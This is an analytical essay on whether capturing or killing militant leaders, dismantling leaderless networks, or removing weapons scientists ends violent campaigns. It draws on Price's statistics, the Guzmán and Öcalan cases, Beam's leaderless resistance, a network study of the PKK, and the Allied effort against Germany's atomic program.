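After a drone strike killed Zawahiri, he could no longer tell al-Qaeda's affiliates whom to follow. A captured leader can still give such instructions if his captors let the messages through. The captors can also question him, bargain with him, or let his followers see him looking ordinary and beaten.

Price collects arguments for both capturing and killing leaders. Some researchers think members lose heart when they see their leader in custody, and that imprisoning him demonstrates the authority of the law. Others favor killing because it warns successors what to expect and makes the group use money and people to protect them. But a dead leader may become a martyr, and he can't agree to stop fighting, as Hakimullah Mehsud of the Pakistani Taliban might have done had he lived.

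Capture has its own risks. A prisoner gives the group a reason to take hostages. In 1977 the Red Army Faction kidnapped and killed Hanns Martin Schleyer, a West German industrialist, while trying to free Baader and other prisoners. Prisoners also get out, as Yahya Sinwar did when Israel released him in an exchange in 2011. He went on to lead Hamas in Gaza and plan the attack of October 2023. A prisoner may also tell his followers to keep fighting, as Guzmán did at first.

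### Price's results by method

Price sorted removals into killings, captures, and captures followed by killing. The last category covers leaders whom the state executed and those who died of wounds it had inflicted, often during brutal interrogations. In survival models like those in Price's main analysis, all three raised the rate at which groups ended. Which one raised it most depended on how the model was set up:

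| What the model counts | Largest increase | Smallest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Only a group's first removal | Capture followed by killing | Killing |
| Effects that last until the next removal | Capture | Capture followed by killing |
| Effects that last two years | Capture followed by killing | Price does not rank the other two |

Price's article ranks the three estimated effects but doesn't give their sizes. The ranking means very little, because Price found that the effects did not differ by more than chance could explain. In the two-year model, capture followed by killing had the largest effect, but that estimate was also the least certain. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, probably because few leaders died that way.

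These results don't show that the methods work equally well. Dividing Price's 131 groups by method leaves so few in each category that the tests could easily miss a large difference. Price also takes the first model as a sign that killing deters successors, but killing had the smallest effect of the three methods in that model, and losing a leader could hasten a group's end without deterring successors.

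Whether a state captures or kills a leader depends partly on how much control it has where the leader is. Police can arrest someone in a city they control, but a leader in mountains beyond their reach is more likely to die in an air strike or a firefight. Groups whose leaders are captured may therefore be the ones the state was already better placed to defeat, which would make capture look more effective than it is.

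The categories also don't distinguish captured leaders by what they did next, so a leader who called for peace and one who stayed silent both count as captures. The best evidence on whether this difference matters comes from individual cases, two of which are much more famous than the rest.

### Guzmán and the Shining Path

The Shining Path began its war against the Peruvian state in 1980. It grew from a few hundred members to between 10,000 and 20,000 militants, according to Freeman. *Hatun Willakuy*, the abridged report of Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, describes how the party revolved around Guzmán. Members signed letters promising him their lives. At a party congress in 1988 and 1989, he made his ideas, known as Gonzalo Thought, the official doctrine, and critics had to denounce themselves in front of the others. From then on, he alone could choose the party's leaders.

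Yet Guzmán could go months without contact with the party's Lima organization, even though he was living in the city, and he sometimes learned from television what party members had done there.

On September 12, 1992, police arrested Guzmán in a house in Lima along with Elena Iparraguirre, his partner and a fellow member of the party's top committee. Nobody resisted. Freeman reports that the police also seized a computer with information on 23,430 members. They arrested 200 people within days, more than 1,000 within weeks and 7,000 within two years. Twelve of the nineteen central committee members were in custody about three months after his arrest.

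Many observers had expected the group to cope better. *The Sendero File* (1992), a Federation of American Scientists bulletin on the war published a few weeks after the capture, called the arrest a huge setback but described the group as resilient because it had a written doctrine, income from the cocaine trade, and regional commanders used to making their own decisions. Jordan's theory would predict resilience for much the same reasons. The bulletin also said the government probably lacked the staff or money to exploit the intelligence it had seized, an assessment that proved badly wrong.

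Twelve days after the arrest, the government showed Guzmán to the press in a cage, wearing a striped prison suit. He gave a speech ordering his followers to continue the war. The leaders who were still free treated the speech as their instructions for the next year. They did not know that on October 20, less than six weeks after his arrest, he had asked his guards to tell the government he wanted peace talks.

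The public learned of this on October 1, 1993, when President Alberto Fujimori read the United Nations a letter from Guzmán. Guzmán proposed that the party dissolve its army and destroy its weapons in return for an amnesty and the release of its jailed members. The government brought other jailed leaders to see him, and they endorsed the proposal. But Fujimori publicly refused the deal and mainly used the letters to win a referendum on a new constitution that month, after which the talks stopped.

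Guzmán had expected resistance, and thought that winning over a tenth of the party would be enough to start with. The leaders still at large rejected the proposal. They suggested that the letters were a trick or that the authorities had brainwashed him, since he had always said that negotiating meant surrender. Their faction, Proseguir ("carry on"), fought on under Óscar Ramírez Durand. *The Sendero File* had predicted that the party would split, perhaps between regions or between politicians and fighters, but it split over whether to obey Guzmán.

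Violence fell considerably, and the group was soon operating in only two areas, the Upper Huallaga and Ene valleys. *Hatun Willakuy* treats Ramírez Durand's arrest in July 1999 as more or less the end of the armed campaign. But remnants survived in the jungle, and the authorities blamed one of them for an ambush that killed seven police officers in February 2023, more than thirty years after Guzmán's capture.

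### How much the capture contributed

The Shining Path was losing the countryside well before 1992. Many peasant communities had welcomed it at first because it punished thieves and corrupt officials. They turned against it when it demanded their goods and killed people who disobeyed. They formed patrols called *rondas*, many of which allied with the army and received its weapons. In the highland area of Alto Canipaco alone, the army had registered 1,568 patrol members by 1992.

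The party's regional leaders reported serious difficulties in early 1989, but Guzmán ordered them to escalate. He announced that the party was reaching "strategic equilibrium" with the state and told its columns to fight as battalions. A battalion might consist of five armed fighters and forty peasants. Ramírez Durand later said Guzmán "was fighting a Nintendo war".

The car bombs that terrified Lima in 1992 were partly a response to these defeats, so simply comparing violence before and after the capture starts from a peak that the group might not have been able to sustain. The arrest was also the last of a series. A small police intelligence unit had spent more than two years dismantling the party's organization in the capital, including its newspaper and much of its support network, and would presumably have continued if Guzmán had escaped.

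Even so, the capture probably turned a slow decline into a fast one. The group lost most of its central committee within months and retreated to two valleys, which is hard to reconcile with Jordan's view that it withstood the capture until Ramírez Durand's arrest in 1999. That arrest seems to have finished off a group that was already a fraction of its former size.

It is less clear how much of the damage depended on Guzmán being alive. The police would have found the same computer if he had died in the raid. The arrests of late 1992 also came long before anyone outside the government knew he wanted peace, so his call for it did not cause them. A missile would have destroyed the files as well as killing him, but that is a reason to send police even if the leader might die in the raid.

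Freeman credits the peace call with the surrender of more than 3,000 members. Some of them had another reason to surrender, since Peru had passed a "repentance law" that offered lenient treatment to members who left. About 150 people had already come forward by October 1992, a year before Guzmán's letter became public. The letter probably persuaded others and certainly divided the leadership, but nobody can say how many of the 3,000 would have surrendered anyway.

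Guzmán later told the commission that he could have rebuilt the leadership and continued the war if he had been free and every other member in prison, but that the others could not do so while he was in prison. He had spent years telling his followers that he was irreplaceable, so his statement is weak evidence that he was.

### Öcalan and the PKK

Abdullah Öcalan founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, in 1978, and it took up arms against Turkey in 1984. The conflict has killed more than 40,000 people, according to widely cited estimates in Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). Öcalan ran the party from Syria until October 1998, when the Syrian government made him leave after Turkey threatened to attack. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya the following February. Kurdish protesters occupied embassies across Europe, and several set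 themselves on fire.

A Turkish court sentenced Öcalan to death in June 1999. At his trial he offered to help end the war, and in August he told the PKK to stop fighting and withdraw from Turkey. Its commanders obeyed. Fighting dropped and stayed low for almost five years. Turkey did not execute him, and after it abolished the death penalty for peacetime crimes in 2002, a court changed his sentence to life imprisonment.

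The PKK had other reasons to seek a ceasefire. The Turkish army had been gaining ground for years, and the group had just lost its refuge in Syria. Öcalan had also declared ceasefires in 1993, 1995 and 1998, while he was free. Capture gave him a new, personal reason to want peace, but he may already have been looking for a way to end the war.

The PKK had kept its weapons and its bases in northern Iraq. In June 2004 it called off the ceasefire, complaining that Turkey had continued its military operations and offered no political settlement. Öcalan was still in the same prison, and most of the movement still regarded him as its leader. In 2013 he called another ceasefire during talks with the government. The talks broke down in 2015, and fighting then spread into the cities of southeastern Turkey and killed thousands of people over the next few years.

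Whether the capture worked therefore depends on when one judges it. By 2003 it looked like one of the great successes of leadership removal. In 2012 Price still cited scholars who credited such arrests with ending both the PKK and the Shining Path, although the PKK had been fighting again for eight years.

In February 2025 Öcalan called on the PKK to dissolve, after an ally of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan publicly suggested that he do so. That May, 26 years after his capture, the group announced that it would disarm and disband.

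### Disarmament in 2026

On August 10, 2026, Turkey's parliament passed a law to support the process by 468 votes to 88. Xinhua reports that the law lets lower-ranking members return from Iraq if they took no part in killings or other serious crimes. It excludes senior leaders and Öcalan. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), the benefits start only once security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and given up all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms this. Prosecutors will then defer eligible cases for five or ten years, depending on the maximum sentence for the offense.

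This sequence requires the PKK to give up its weapons before its members know how the state will treat them. Cemil Bayik, one of its senior leaders, objected that the law does not clearly link disarmament to a place in democratic politics, and warned that the process could stall (The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*). Durmuş (2026) reported in a pro-government newspaper that the group had evacuated several camps in Iraq by mid-October, but that the process was still incomplete (*PKK takes small step but terror-free Türkiye still in progress*).

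In late November, Inkstick's *After the PKK Disarms, What Future Awaits Its Fighters?* (2026) described the PKK as having laid down its weapons, but its former fighters' reintegration and political rights as unsettled. No earlier peace effort got that far, but this is still short of the official confirmation that the law requires. The government still needs Öcalan's help. In September, a pro-Kurdish party said he was among those taking part in the contacts over disarmament (Hürriyet Daily News' *DEM Party says expecting progress on PKK disarmament*).

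### Losing a leader or using his authority

The two cases differ, though they are often cited together. The Shining Path lost Guzmán, the one person who could settle its disputes, and the police used what they had found to arrest most of its other leaders. When he tried to use his authority from prison, much of the remaining party refused to follow him.

The PKK replaced Öcalan as its day-to-day commander, but he in effect remained its leader. The ceasefires of 1999 and 2013 and the decision to disband all followed his instructions. This makes the PKK better evidence about negotiating with an imprisoned leader than about the effect of losing one. Öcalan might also have made peace without being captured, as other leaders have. If Turkey had killed him in 1999, his commanders might have given up or fought on for decades, but nobody else would have had the standing to order them all out of Turkey.

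Öcalan's authority alone was not enough to end the fighting. He was in the same prison in 1999, 2004, 2015 and 2025, but over those years the PKK stopped fighting, started again, and eventually agreed to disband. Most of the changes were outside the prison, including what the government offered and how well the PKK was doing militarily. Guzmán's followers also had good reason to doubt he was speaking freely, and Fujimori offered them nothing in return for stopping.

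A captured leader is much less useful to his captors if few people follow him. Morocco arrested the first leader of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group in 1993. The group spent about three months without an agreed leader and then grew, reaching between 5,000 and 10,000 militants around 1996 or 1997. According to Freeman, the group was then a loose collection of armed bands that did not depend on its leader for ideas or direction.

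A group can also give up violence without a peace deal. After Japanese police imprisoned Asahara and the rest of Aum Shinrikyo's leadership in 1995, what was left of the cult became a small, peaceful sect and eventually apologized for its crimes. Freeman argues that this happened because nobody who tried to replace Asahara could inspire members as he had. But because the whole leadership was imprisoned, the case provides little evidence about the effect of capturing Asahara alone.

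### Why two famous cases prove little

Suppose that someone had picked two captures at random and both had led to the group's defeat. If captures really succeeded only 22 percent of the time, this would still happen in about one case in twenty:

0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05

Two successes out of two would therefore be compatible with almost any success rate above that. These cases are also famous because violence fell so dramatically after the captures, so they are not a random sample. The 1993 arrest in Morocco is obscure because it achieved so little. Johnston similarly criticizes most of the earlier research on leadership removal for studying cases that varied too little to show what caused the results.

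The successes are also less clear than their reputation suggests. The Shining Path was already in retreat, and the PKK went back to war. Neither case shows how the same group would have fared if the state had killed its leader instead, which is the most important comparison. Price compares killings with captures across many groups, but the estimated effects of the two cannot be distinguished.

Even if the lesson drawn from Guzmán and Öcalan is correct, it might not apply to many other groups. Both men had founded strict, centralized parties and taught members to revere their leader, so their orders from prison had unusual influence. Such orders would have much less influence in a movement whose members had never taken orders from anyone.

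## Movements designed to work without leaders

Leaderless resistance is action by individuals or small cells who share a cause but take no orders. The phrase probably comes from Ulius Amoss, an American spy who ran a private intelligence service after the Second World War, according to *Ulius L. Amoss papers*, the University of Oregon Libraries' guide to his documents. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader, made it famous with an essay he wrote in 1983 and republished in 1992. Beam dates Amoss's first writing on the subject to April 1962, five months after Amoss died, so either it appeared posthumously or Beam got the date wrong. Americans may have used the method before Beam described it, since *'Leaderless Resistance'*, a later article on its origins, traces it to the National Socialist Liberation Front, a neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s.

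### An answer to informers

*Leaderless Resistance* (Beam, 1992) starts from the danger of informers. In a pyramid, with a leader at the top and followers below, an informer can expose everyone beneath him and often people above him. Communist parties limited the damage by dividing members into cells that knew nothing of each other, but a headquarters still had to direct and fund the cells. Beam's movement had no such headquarters, money or foreign sponsor, so he proposed keeping the cells without a headquarters. He admitted that there was much to say against the idea and called it a "child of necessity".

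Events soon made the argument look stronger. The Order, a white supremacist group with ties to Beam, robbed banks and armored cars and murdered a radio host in 1984. Federal agents killed its leader in a shootout that December and recovered evidence about the group. According to Lewis and Ingram's *Founding Fathers of the Modern American Neo-Nazi Movement* (2023), a grand jury then indicted 24 members, of whom 23 pleaded guilty or were convicted. The other killed a state trooper days after the indictment and received a life sentence for it. In 1987 prosecutors charged Beam and thirteen others with plotting to overthrow the government. A jury acquitted them all, and Beam republished the essay four years later.

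Beam's main historical example is weaker. He claims that the committees of correspondence, which organized opposition to Britain before the American Revolution, needed no central direction. But the committees existed to write to one another, and colonial assemblies set up many of them. They show that people can coordinate without a single leader, which is much easier than coordinating without any contact.

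### What replaces orders

Beam expected people with the same outlook to react to events in similar ways. Newspapers, leaflets and computers would keep them informed, and each person would decide when to act, or would copy someone who already had.

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a radical environmentalist group, turned this into a short set of rules. Anyone could act in its name if they caused economic damage to businesses that harmed nature, educated the public, and took care not to hurt people or animals. Garfinkel's *Leaderless resistance today*, a 2003 study of several such movements, explains how news coverage then partly replaces a leader's guidance. Reporters cover spectacular arsons and ignore failed ones, so sympathizers learn which actions attract attention and imitate them. For example, an attack on a dealership selling sport utility vehicles gave others a new kind of target.

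A movement that relies on imitation has very little control over what its followers do. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a teenager whose antisemitism took shape after two attacks by others in 2019. He saw Jews and a supposedly Jewish-controlled government as his main enemies, but he attacked gay people.

### What a movement gives up

A movement without leaders cannot easily combine its members' efforts. Beam left it to each person to acquire the necessary skills, whereas an organization can train recruits and learn from its failures. Money is also harder to raise and share. The Order stole $3.8 million in one robbery and gave some of it to allied groups, which would be difficult for people who don't know each other.

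The most important thing a movement loses by having no leaders may be the ability to stop. Garfinkel points out that nobody can negotiate with an ideology or order its followers to accept a compromise. The PKK's fighters left Turkey in 1999 because their captured leader told them to, but no one could have given such an order to everyone who had read Beam's essay. People who become more moderate leave, and their old writings and attacks go on attracting recruits. A movement could even have no active members for several years, long enough to count as ended under the two-year rule that Price and Jordan use, and then start again when somebody discovers its texts.

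Garfinkel considers leaderless resistance a desperate strategy for movements that lack popular support and fear infiltration. The strategy can sustain a campaign of damage, but political change usually requires people to organize and make decisions together. Timothy McVeigh, who had read Beam's essay according to his lawyer, killed 168 people in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Defense One's *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (2019) notes that the bombing brought condemnation instead of the revolution he wanted.

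### Sageman, Hoffman and al-Qaeda

In 2008 two American terrorism researchers argued publicly about whether al-Qaeda's followers in the West still needed its leaders. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, had written in *Leaderless Jihad* that the threat now came mainly from informal local groups, often friends who radicalized together and found ideas and encouragement online. Bruce Hoffman replied that al-Qaeda's core had regrouped in Pakistan and was directing attacks again.

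The answer affected budgets as well as reputations. According to *A Not Very Private Feud Over Terrorism* (2008), a newspaper report on the quarrel, money should keep going to the CIA, the military and the State Department if the threat came from al-Qaeda's leaders abroad. If it came from groups of friends, there was a stronger case for spending more on domestic policing.

Sageman's evidence came from more than 500 profiles of jihadists, trial transcripts in eight countries and conversations with police. Hoffman relied more on intelligence assessments. In 2006 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said the service knew of nearly 30 plots, often with links to al-Qaeda in Pakistan. In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies called al-Qaeda the most serious threat to the country and said its central leadership was still planning major attacks.

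Each criticized the other's sources. Sageman preferred court records because defendants can challenge the government's claims. Hoffman objected that nobody could check Sageman's new findings because he had not published the list of people behind them, though he had done so for an earlier book. Sageman also denied writing off al-Qaeda's core. He said that it was still dangerous but contained, and that the new groups were the main threat but not the only one, so the two disagreed less than the title of his newer book suggests.

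Later evidence strengthened Hoffman's case on the most serious plots. In documents that German police found in 2011, an al-Qaeda organizer described how the group had trained and guided the men who bombed London in July 2005, killing 52 people. Al-Qaeda had also directed the 2006 plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic. The letters from bin Laden's house showed that he was still trying to plan attacks, despite the shortage of skilled people.

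Sageman was right about the number of plots. According to a review of one of his later books published by FPRI (2017), a US foreign-policy institute, he found that most jihadist plots and attacks in the West in the decade after September 11, 2001 involved nobody with a significant connection to a foreign terrorist group. Both findings can be true if most plots are local and amateurish while the few with outside help are much more dangerous. *Jihad Dramatically Transformed* (Tucker, 2010) questioned Sageman's separate claim that the internet was changing how terrorists interacted.

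The Islamic State later used every arrangement that the two men had argued about. In November 2015, trained fighters it had sent to Paris killed 130 people. In June 2016, a man in Orlando killed 49 people and declared his allegiance to the group, but investigators found no sign that it had directed him. A lone attacker can therefore be extremely deadly.

In other cases, the group's members guided attackers remotely. A man who blew himself up in Ansbach, Germany, in July 2016 had been exchanging messages with a contact until shortly before the explosion. He had no accomplice with him, but the contact was advising him, possibly from thousands of miles away. Losing that contact could have stopped him or made him less capable, but it would not have affected someone who had only watched the group's videos.

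### Attacks by individuals and online networks

People acting alone carried out 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in Western countries over the past five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. They were also three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. Plotters who confide in nobody have no accomplice to betray them, but some of the gap may exist because nobody records a failed plot when one person abandons a plan without telling anyone.

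People who attack alone may also have had contact with others. The index counts the people who carry out an attack, and investigators may need months to discover an online adviser. Some major attacks involve more than one attacker. Two men killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, more than a quarter of the West's 57 terrorism deaths that year.

Organizations still carry out most terrorist killings worldwide. Four organizations and their affiliates were responsible for about 70 percent of the 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025. This fits a 2008 remark by one of Hoffman's supporters that leaderless movements do not achieve much. But those four organizations are fighting wars in weak states, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the same people could do without leaders in a rich country.

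Some of the newest networks have no formal organization and not much of a political program. Vision of Humanity, the institute's website, describes extremists who act independently but take their ideas and methods from online communities. They are often very young. Minors accounted for 42 percent of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America in 2025, although the authorities foiled nearly all the plots involving them.

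One such network, 764, coerces children into harming themselves. Police in Texas arrested its teenage founder in 2021, and a court later sentenced him to 80 years. Others kept running groups under the name, and in 2025 the FBI said it had more than 250 investigations into 764 and similar networks. The founder was evidently not essential to the network's survival, though nobody knows how much larger it would have become if he had stayed free.

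These communities do depend on places to meet. Defense One reports that 8chan, a forum popular with white supremacists, went offline after a mass shooting in El Paso in 2019. Many users were likely to find another forum, but earlier research suggested that extremist communities shrink when they have to move repeatedly.

### Why the best-connected people matter

A network can withstand the loss of many members and still be vulnerable to the loss of a few. For example, a movement might have five organizers who all know one another and 100 other members, each of whom knows one organizer and nobody else. Everybody can reach everybody else through the organizers. If five of the 105 people leave at random, there is a 78 percent chance that all the organizers remain and nobody else loses contact. If the five organizers leave, the other 100 have no connections.

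A little duplication makes a large difference. Suppose that each of the 100 people knows two organizers, with ten people for every possible pair, and that three organizers leave:

| Each person knows | Still connected | Cut off |
|---|---|---|
| One organizer | 40 | 60 |
| Two organizers | 70 | 30 |

Malcolm Sparrow, whom Garfinkel cites, adds that the damage depends both on how central the missing person was and on whether anyone else can do their work. This is close to Price's two conditions. The organizers in the example might have hundreds of contacts, but if anyone can copy their address books, the network will soon recover.

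### Photographs of the PKK

Researchers rarely know who is connected to whom in a secret organization. In *Insurgency as Complex Network*, Ballinger (2022) used 19,115 photographs from obituaries that the PKK had published online to infer these connections. Software grouped pictures of the same face and linked people who appeared together in a photograph. The resulting network contained 2,999 people, of whom 491 belonged to one connected group. Many of the rest had no links.

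A few people had far more links than the others. The share of people with k links was roughly proportional to k^-2.58, so people with ten links were about a sixth as common as people with five. Researchers call networks with this pattern scale-free. They tend to survive random losses because most members have few links, but in theory, losing the best-connected members will break them apart.

Ballinger tested the prediction by removing people at random from the thirty most central members, repeating each test 1,000 times, and measuring how much of the main group was still connected:

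| Number removed from the top thirty | Usual result | Less common result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost no change | The connected group shrank by up to 20% |
| 15 | Well over 60% stayed connected | Larger or smaller losses, depending on who was removed |
| 27 | Almost nothing stayed connected | About 20% stayed connected, and in rare cases over 40% |

The first row does not show that the PKK could easily lose its three most central members. There are 4,060 ways to choose three people from thirty, so there was only about a one in five chance that any of the 1,000 tries removed all of the top three. Ballinger presumes that losing all three caused the unusual 20 percent reductions. They more likely came from losing one or two of them, since about 20 of the 1,000 tries would have included at least two of the top three. The 27 people in the last row are also only about 5 percent of the connected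 group, so a small minority did hold it together.

A photograph shows that two people met, but not that one gave the other orders. Recruits posed with commanders at ceremonies, while an important financier might have avoided cameras. Ballinger checked the links against the rewards that Turkey offered for wanted members, which roughly indicated rank. The number of links per photograph explained 54 percent of the variation in rewards, but only 11 percent without the most senior category. The network is therefore a poor guide to the middle ranks, whose members would have to replace lost leaders.

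The pictures also span decades, so the network can connect people through someone who died years earlier. The network also leaves out the PKK's imprisoned founder. The software found his face on flags, paintings and lapel pins, and Ballinger discarded those images. Yet the PKK agreed to disband when he called for it, and a model that measures only contact between members cannot represent that authority.

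Real networks also rebuild, which the simulated one did not. Ballinger used the dates on some of the photographs to trace how the PKK recovered after 2000. New recruits tended to appear beside established members. Military commanders were at the center of the early growth, and political leaders became more prominent from 2014. Ballinger concludes that killing senior members was unlikely to defeat the group, because it had many other experienced and well-connected people. By contrast, Sageman, whom Ballinger cites, found that the local cells of Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant group in Southeast Asia, could not function without orders after the arrest of its senior leaders.

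### Leaders who are hard to see

Some movements that claim to be leaderless have leaders whom outsiders cannot identify. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign against a British animal-testing company, said it had no official members and did not organize illegal acts. Garfinkel was skeptical because somebody had to be obtaining confidential documents, controlling the websites and telling thousands of people when and where to protest. SHAC was also unusually successful, persuading the company's banks and insurer to abandon it, which would have been hard to achieve without coordination.

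Courts in the United States and Britain later convicted several of SHAC's organizers. The campaign closed in 2014, five years after British judges imprisoned its founders, so other people evidently kept some of it going.

The ELF was less leaderless than it looked. In 2003 Garfinkel described it as perhaps one of the first true examples of leaderless resistance and saw no sign of internal communication. In 2006 US prosecutors charged eleven people with a conspiracy behind many of the best-known attacks of the previous decade. They belonged to a circle that called itself the Family and held secret meetings to share skills. In 1998 its members had set the ELF's most expensive early fire, at a Colorado ski resort. One former member exposed much of the group by secretly recording the others for investigators, as Beam had warned could happen in a pyramid.

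But people with no link to the Family also used the same name. Teenagers on Long Island had burned houses after reading press reports and the ELF's website. Arresting the Family could end its own attacks and deprive others of examples to copy, but those teenagers had not needed its help.

The historian Kathleen Belew thinks that observers often make the opposite mistake with white supremacists, treating connected people as loners. In *The White Power Movement From Reagan to Trump*, an interview with Wiener, she describes leaderless resistance as a tactic of a real movement with a shared history. Boston Review summarizes her view that the tactic has helped activists hide how much they organize. The shared history is a good reason to look for an attacker's friends, advisers and organizers before concluding that there were none, though it does not mean that anyone gave the attacker orders.

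Beam's withdrawal is a rare chance to see what happens when a movement loses its best-known writer. Lewis and Ingram report that he largely stopped working with organized groups after his trial and has given no public speech since 1996. Aryan Nations, which he had represented, faded after losing a lawsuit in 2000. White supremacists still read his essay and use its ideas without needing his direction.

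## Removing scientists from a weapons program

White supremacists can use Beam's essay without Beam, but building a nuclear weapon takes skills that nobody can learn from an essay. States have sometimes tried to stop an enemy's program by killing or capturing the people who have those skills. Researchers writing on Georgia Tech's website have collected nearly 100 such cases between 1944 and 2025. They conclude that losing experts may delay a program but is unlikely to end it.

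Expertise is harder to hand over than command. Iran rapidly replaced the leaders it lost in the 2026 war, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). A constitution or a superior officer can transfer a dead commander's authority in a day, but a new recruit can't quickly replace someone with twenty years' experience of testing explosives. However, dozens of people may share a technical skill, while a country has only one supreme leader at a time. The death of an expert should do the most damage when the program can't go forward without work that hardly anyone else can do.

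### The proposal to kidnap Heisenberg

Chemists in Berlin discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and by 1942 American scientists feared that Germany was ahead in building an atomic bomb. They knew almost nothing about the German work, so they extrapolated from their own. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history drawn from wartime archives, describes a June 1942 letter in which the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German bombs could fall in 1943. The chemist Harold Urey thought it safest to assume that Germany had a year's head start.

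Their fears centered on Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and a founder of quantum mechanics, who had stayed in Germany and was working on uranium. In October 1942 two émigré physicists in the United States, Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, heard that he would lecture in Zurich that December. They first thought of sending someone to talk to him, but the questions would have revealed that the Allies wanted a bomb too. They proposed kidnapping him instead, and Weisskopf, who later called the idea "harebrained", offered to go. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, passed the proposal up to the military authorities, who rejected it outright.

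The proposal also came too late, because by the time Weisskopf and Bethe made it, Germany had no large bomb project for Heisenberg's absence to stop. In June 1942 German researchers had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that with the resources available they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb. The government then dropped the idea, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Research continued on a small scale, mainly towards a reactor.

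### Berg's mission to Zurich

The Allies took another two years to find this out. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime research, reported that "almost no real information is available" and that Germany might be six months to a year ahead. Houghton explains that even good evidence did not reassure the Americans. German physicists were still publishing on subjects that American censors had banned, which suggested that the German government saw little military value in the work, but American analysts decided the articles must be a trick.

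Proposals became more violent while the information stayed poor. In August 1943 the head of US Army intelligence sent the chief of staff a proposal to bomb German research institutes, adding that killing the scientists there "would be particularly advantageous". That December the Danish physicist Niels Bohr showed General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, a sketch that Heisenberg had given him in 1941, probably of a reactor. Oppenheimer assured Groves that the sketch did not show a workable weapon, but *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (Tobey, 2012) reports that Groves decided to act anyway. By February 1944 officers of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, were planning to kidnap Heisenberg, and to kill him if the Germans were about to get him back. They gave up because they didn't know where he was.

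The OSS also had Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher who spoke several languages. He questioned two Italian physicists in Rome in June 1944, and they thought a German bomb would take at least a decade, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. That autumn the OSS learned that Heisenberg would lecture in Zurich again. Berg attended on December 18 with a pistol and orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. Tobey writes that the decision whether to shoot was apparently Berg's alone. Heisenberg gave no such sign. At a dinner later that week Berg heard him lament that Germany was going to lose the war, and American interest in killing him ended.

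Heisenberg's lecture was a poor basis for deciding whether to kill him. A physicist with a secret bomb was very unlikely to mention it to a Swiss audience, so Heisenberg's silence was weak evidence that Germany didn't have one. An ambiguous remark could also have gotten him killed. Berg's orders were also out of date. About a month earlier, the scientific head of another American mission had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to build one soon.

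### What the Alsos mission found

That mission was Alsos, a team of soldiers and scientists that Groves sent into Europe close behind the advancing armies. Its scientific chief, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, knew many of the French and German physicists personally. He had never worked on the American bomb, so he could reveal nothing important if the Germans caught him, and in Houghton's account Goudsmit called himself "expendable".

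In November 1944, Alsos reached the University of Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists. The scientists the team detained would not talk, HistoryNet recounts, but they had left papers behind. Goudsmit worked out from these papers how little progress Germany had made. Much of the value came from what investigators seized along with the people, as with the computer that Peruvian police found when they arrested Guzmán.

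By the end of the war, Alsos had captured most of the main German nuclear scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*. The Allies had three aims in what people often describe as one campaign against the German bomb, and removing a scientist served each aim differently.

The first aim was to deny Germany the scientists' skills. Killing or kidnapping them could do that, but only before Germany lost the war, and only if it was using those skills to build a bomb. The second aim was to learn what Germany knew, which required living scientists or intact papers. Bombing an institute to kill its staff could have burned the evidence that settled the question at Strasbourg.

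The third aim was to keep the scientists from working for the Soviet Union, which was competing with the Western Allies to recruit them. Detaining them or giving them good jobs in the West could achieve this. Keeping them away may have slowed the Soviet bomb a little, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, although American intelligence had thought 1953 the earliest likely date. The Soviet Union had able physicists of its own, other German specialists who had gone to work there, and spies inside the American project.

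### The recordings at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten of the captured scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. Germany had already surrendered, so holding them could serve only the second and third aims. According to Europhysics News (2007), the group consisted of three younger researchers, the physicist Max von Laue, and six professors, including Heisenberg and the chemist Otto Hahn. The British secretly recorded their conversations, and a few senior British and American officials received translations.

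The most useful recordings date from August 6, the day the United States bombed Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news. Once the scientists accepted it, they discussed why Germany had failed and repeatedly brought up the size of the effort. The chemist Paul Harteck said that one part of the work would have needed a hundred people, "and that was impossible". Heisenberg had heard that 180,000 people worked on the American bomb, which Harteck thought was a hundred times the German number. Heisenberg said the physicists would not have had the courage in early 1942 to recommend that the government employ 120,000 men on the project.

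The German scientists disagreed about whether they had wanted to succeed. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had held back on principle. Otto Hahn said he didn't believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which leading scientists had insisted that the work must go ahead. Others blamed the failure on rivalry. Karl Wirtz complained that Walther Gerlach, who ran the project towards the end of the war, and Kurt Diebner, who led a separate group, had worked against the rest.

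The scientists did not know about the microphones, so they were probably franker than they would have been under questioning. But they had reasons to deceive themselves and one another. They expected some Germans to call them saboteurs, and they did not want to look incompetent or eager to arm Hitler. Gerlach warned the others not to say in front of the English that they should have done more. The 1942 decision and the project's small size support their remarks about staff and money, which are therefore more reliable than their remarks about their motives.

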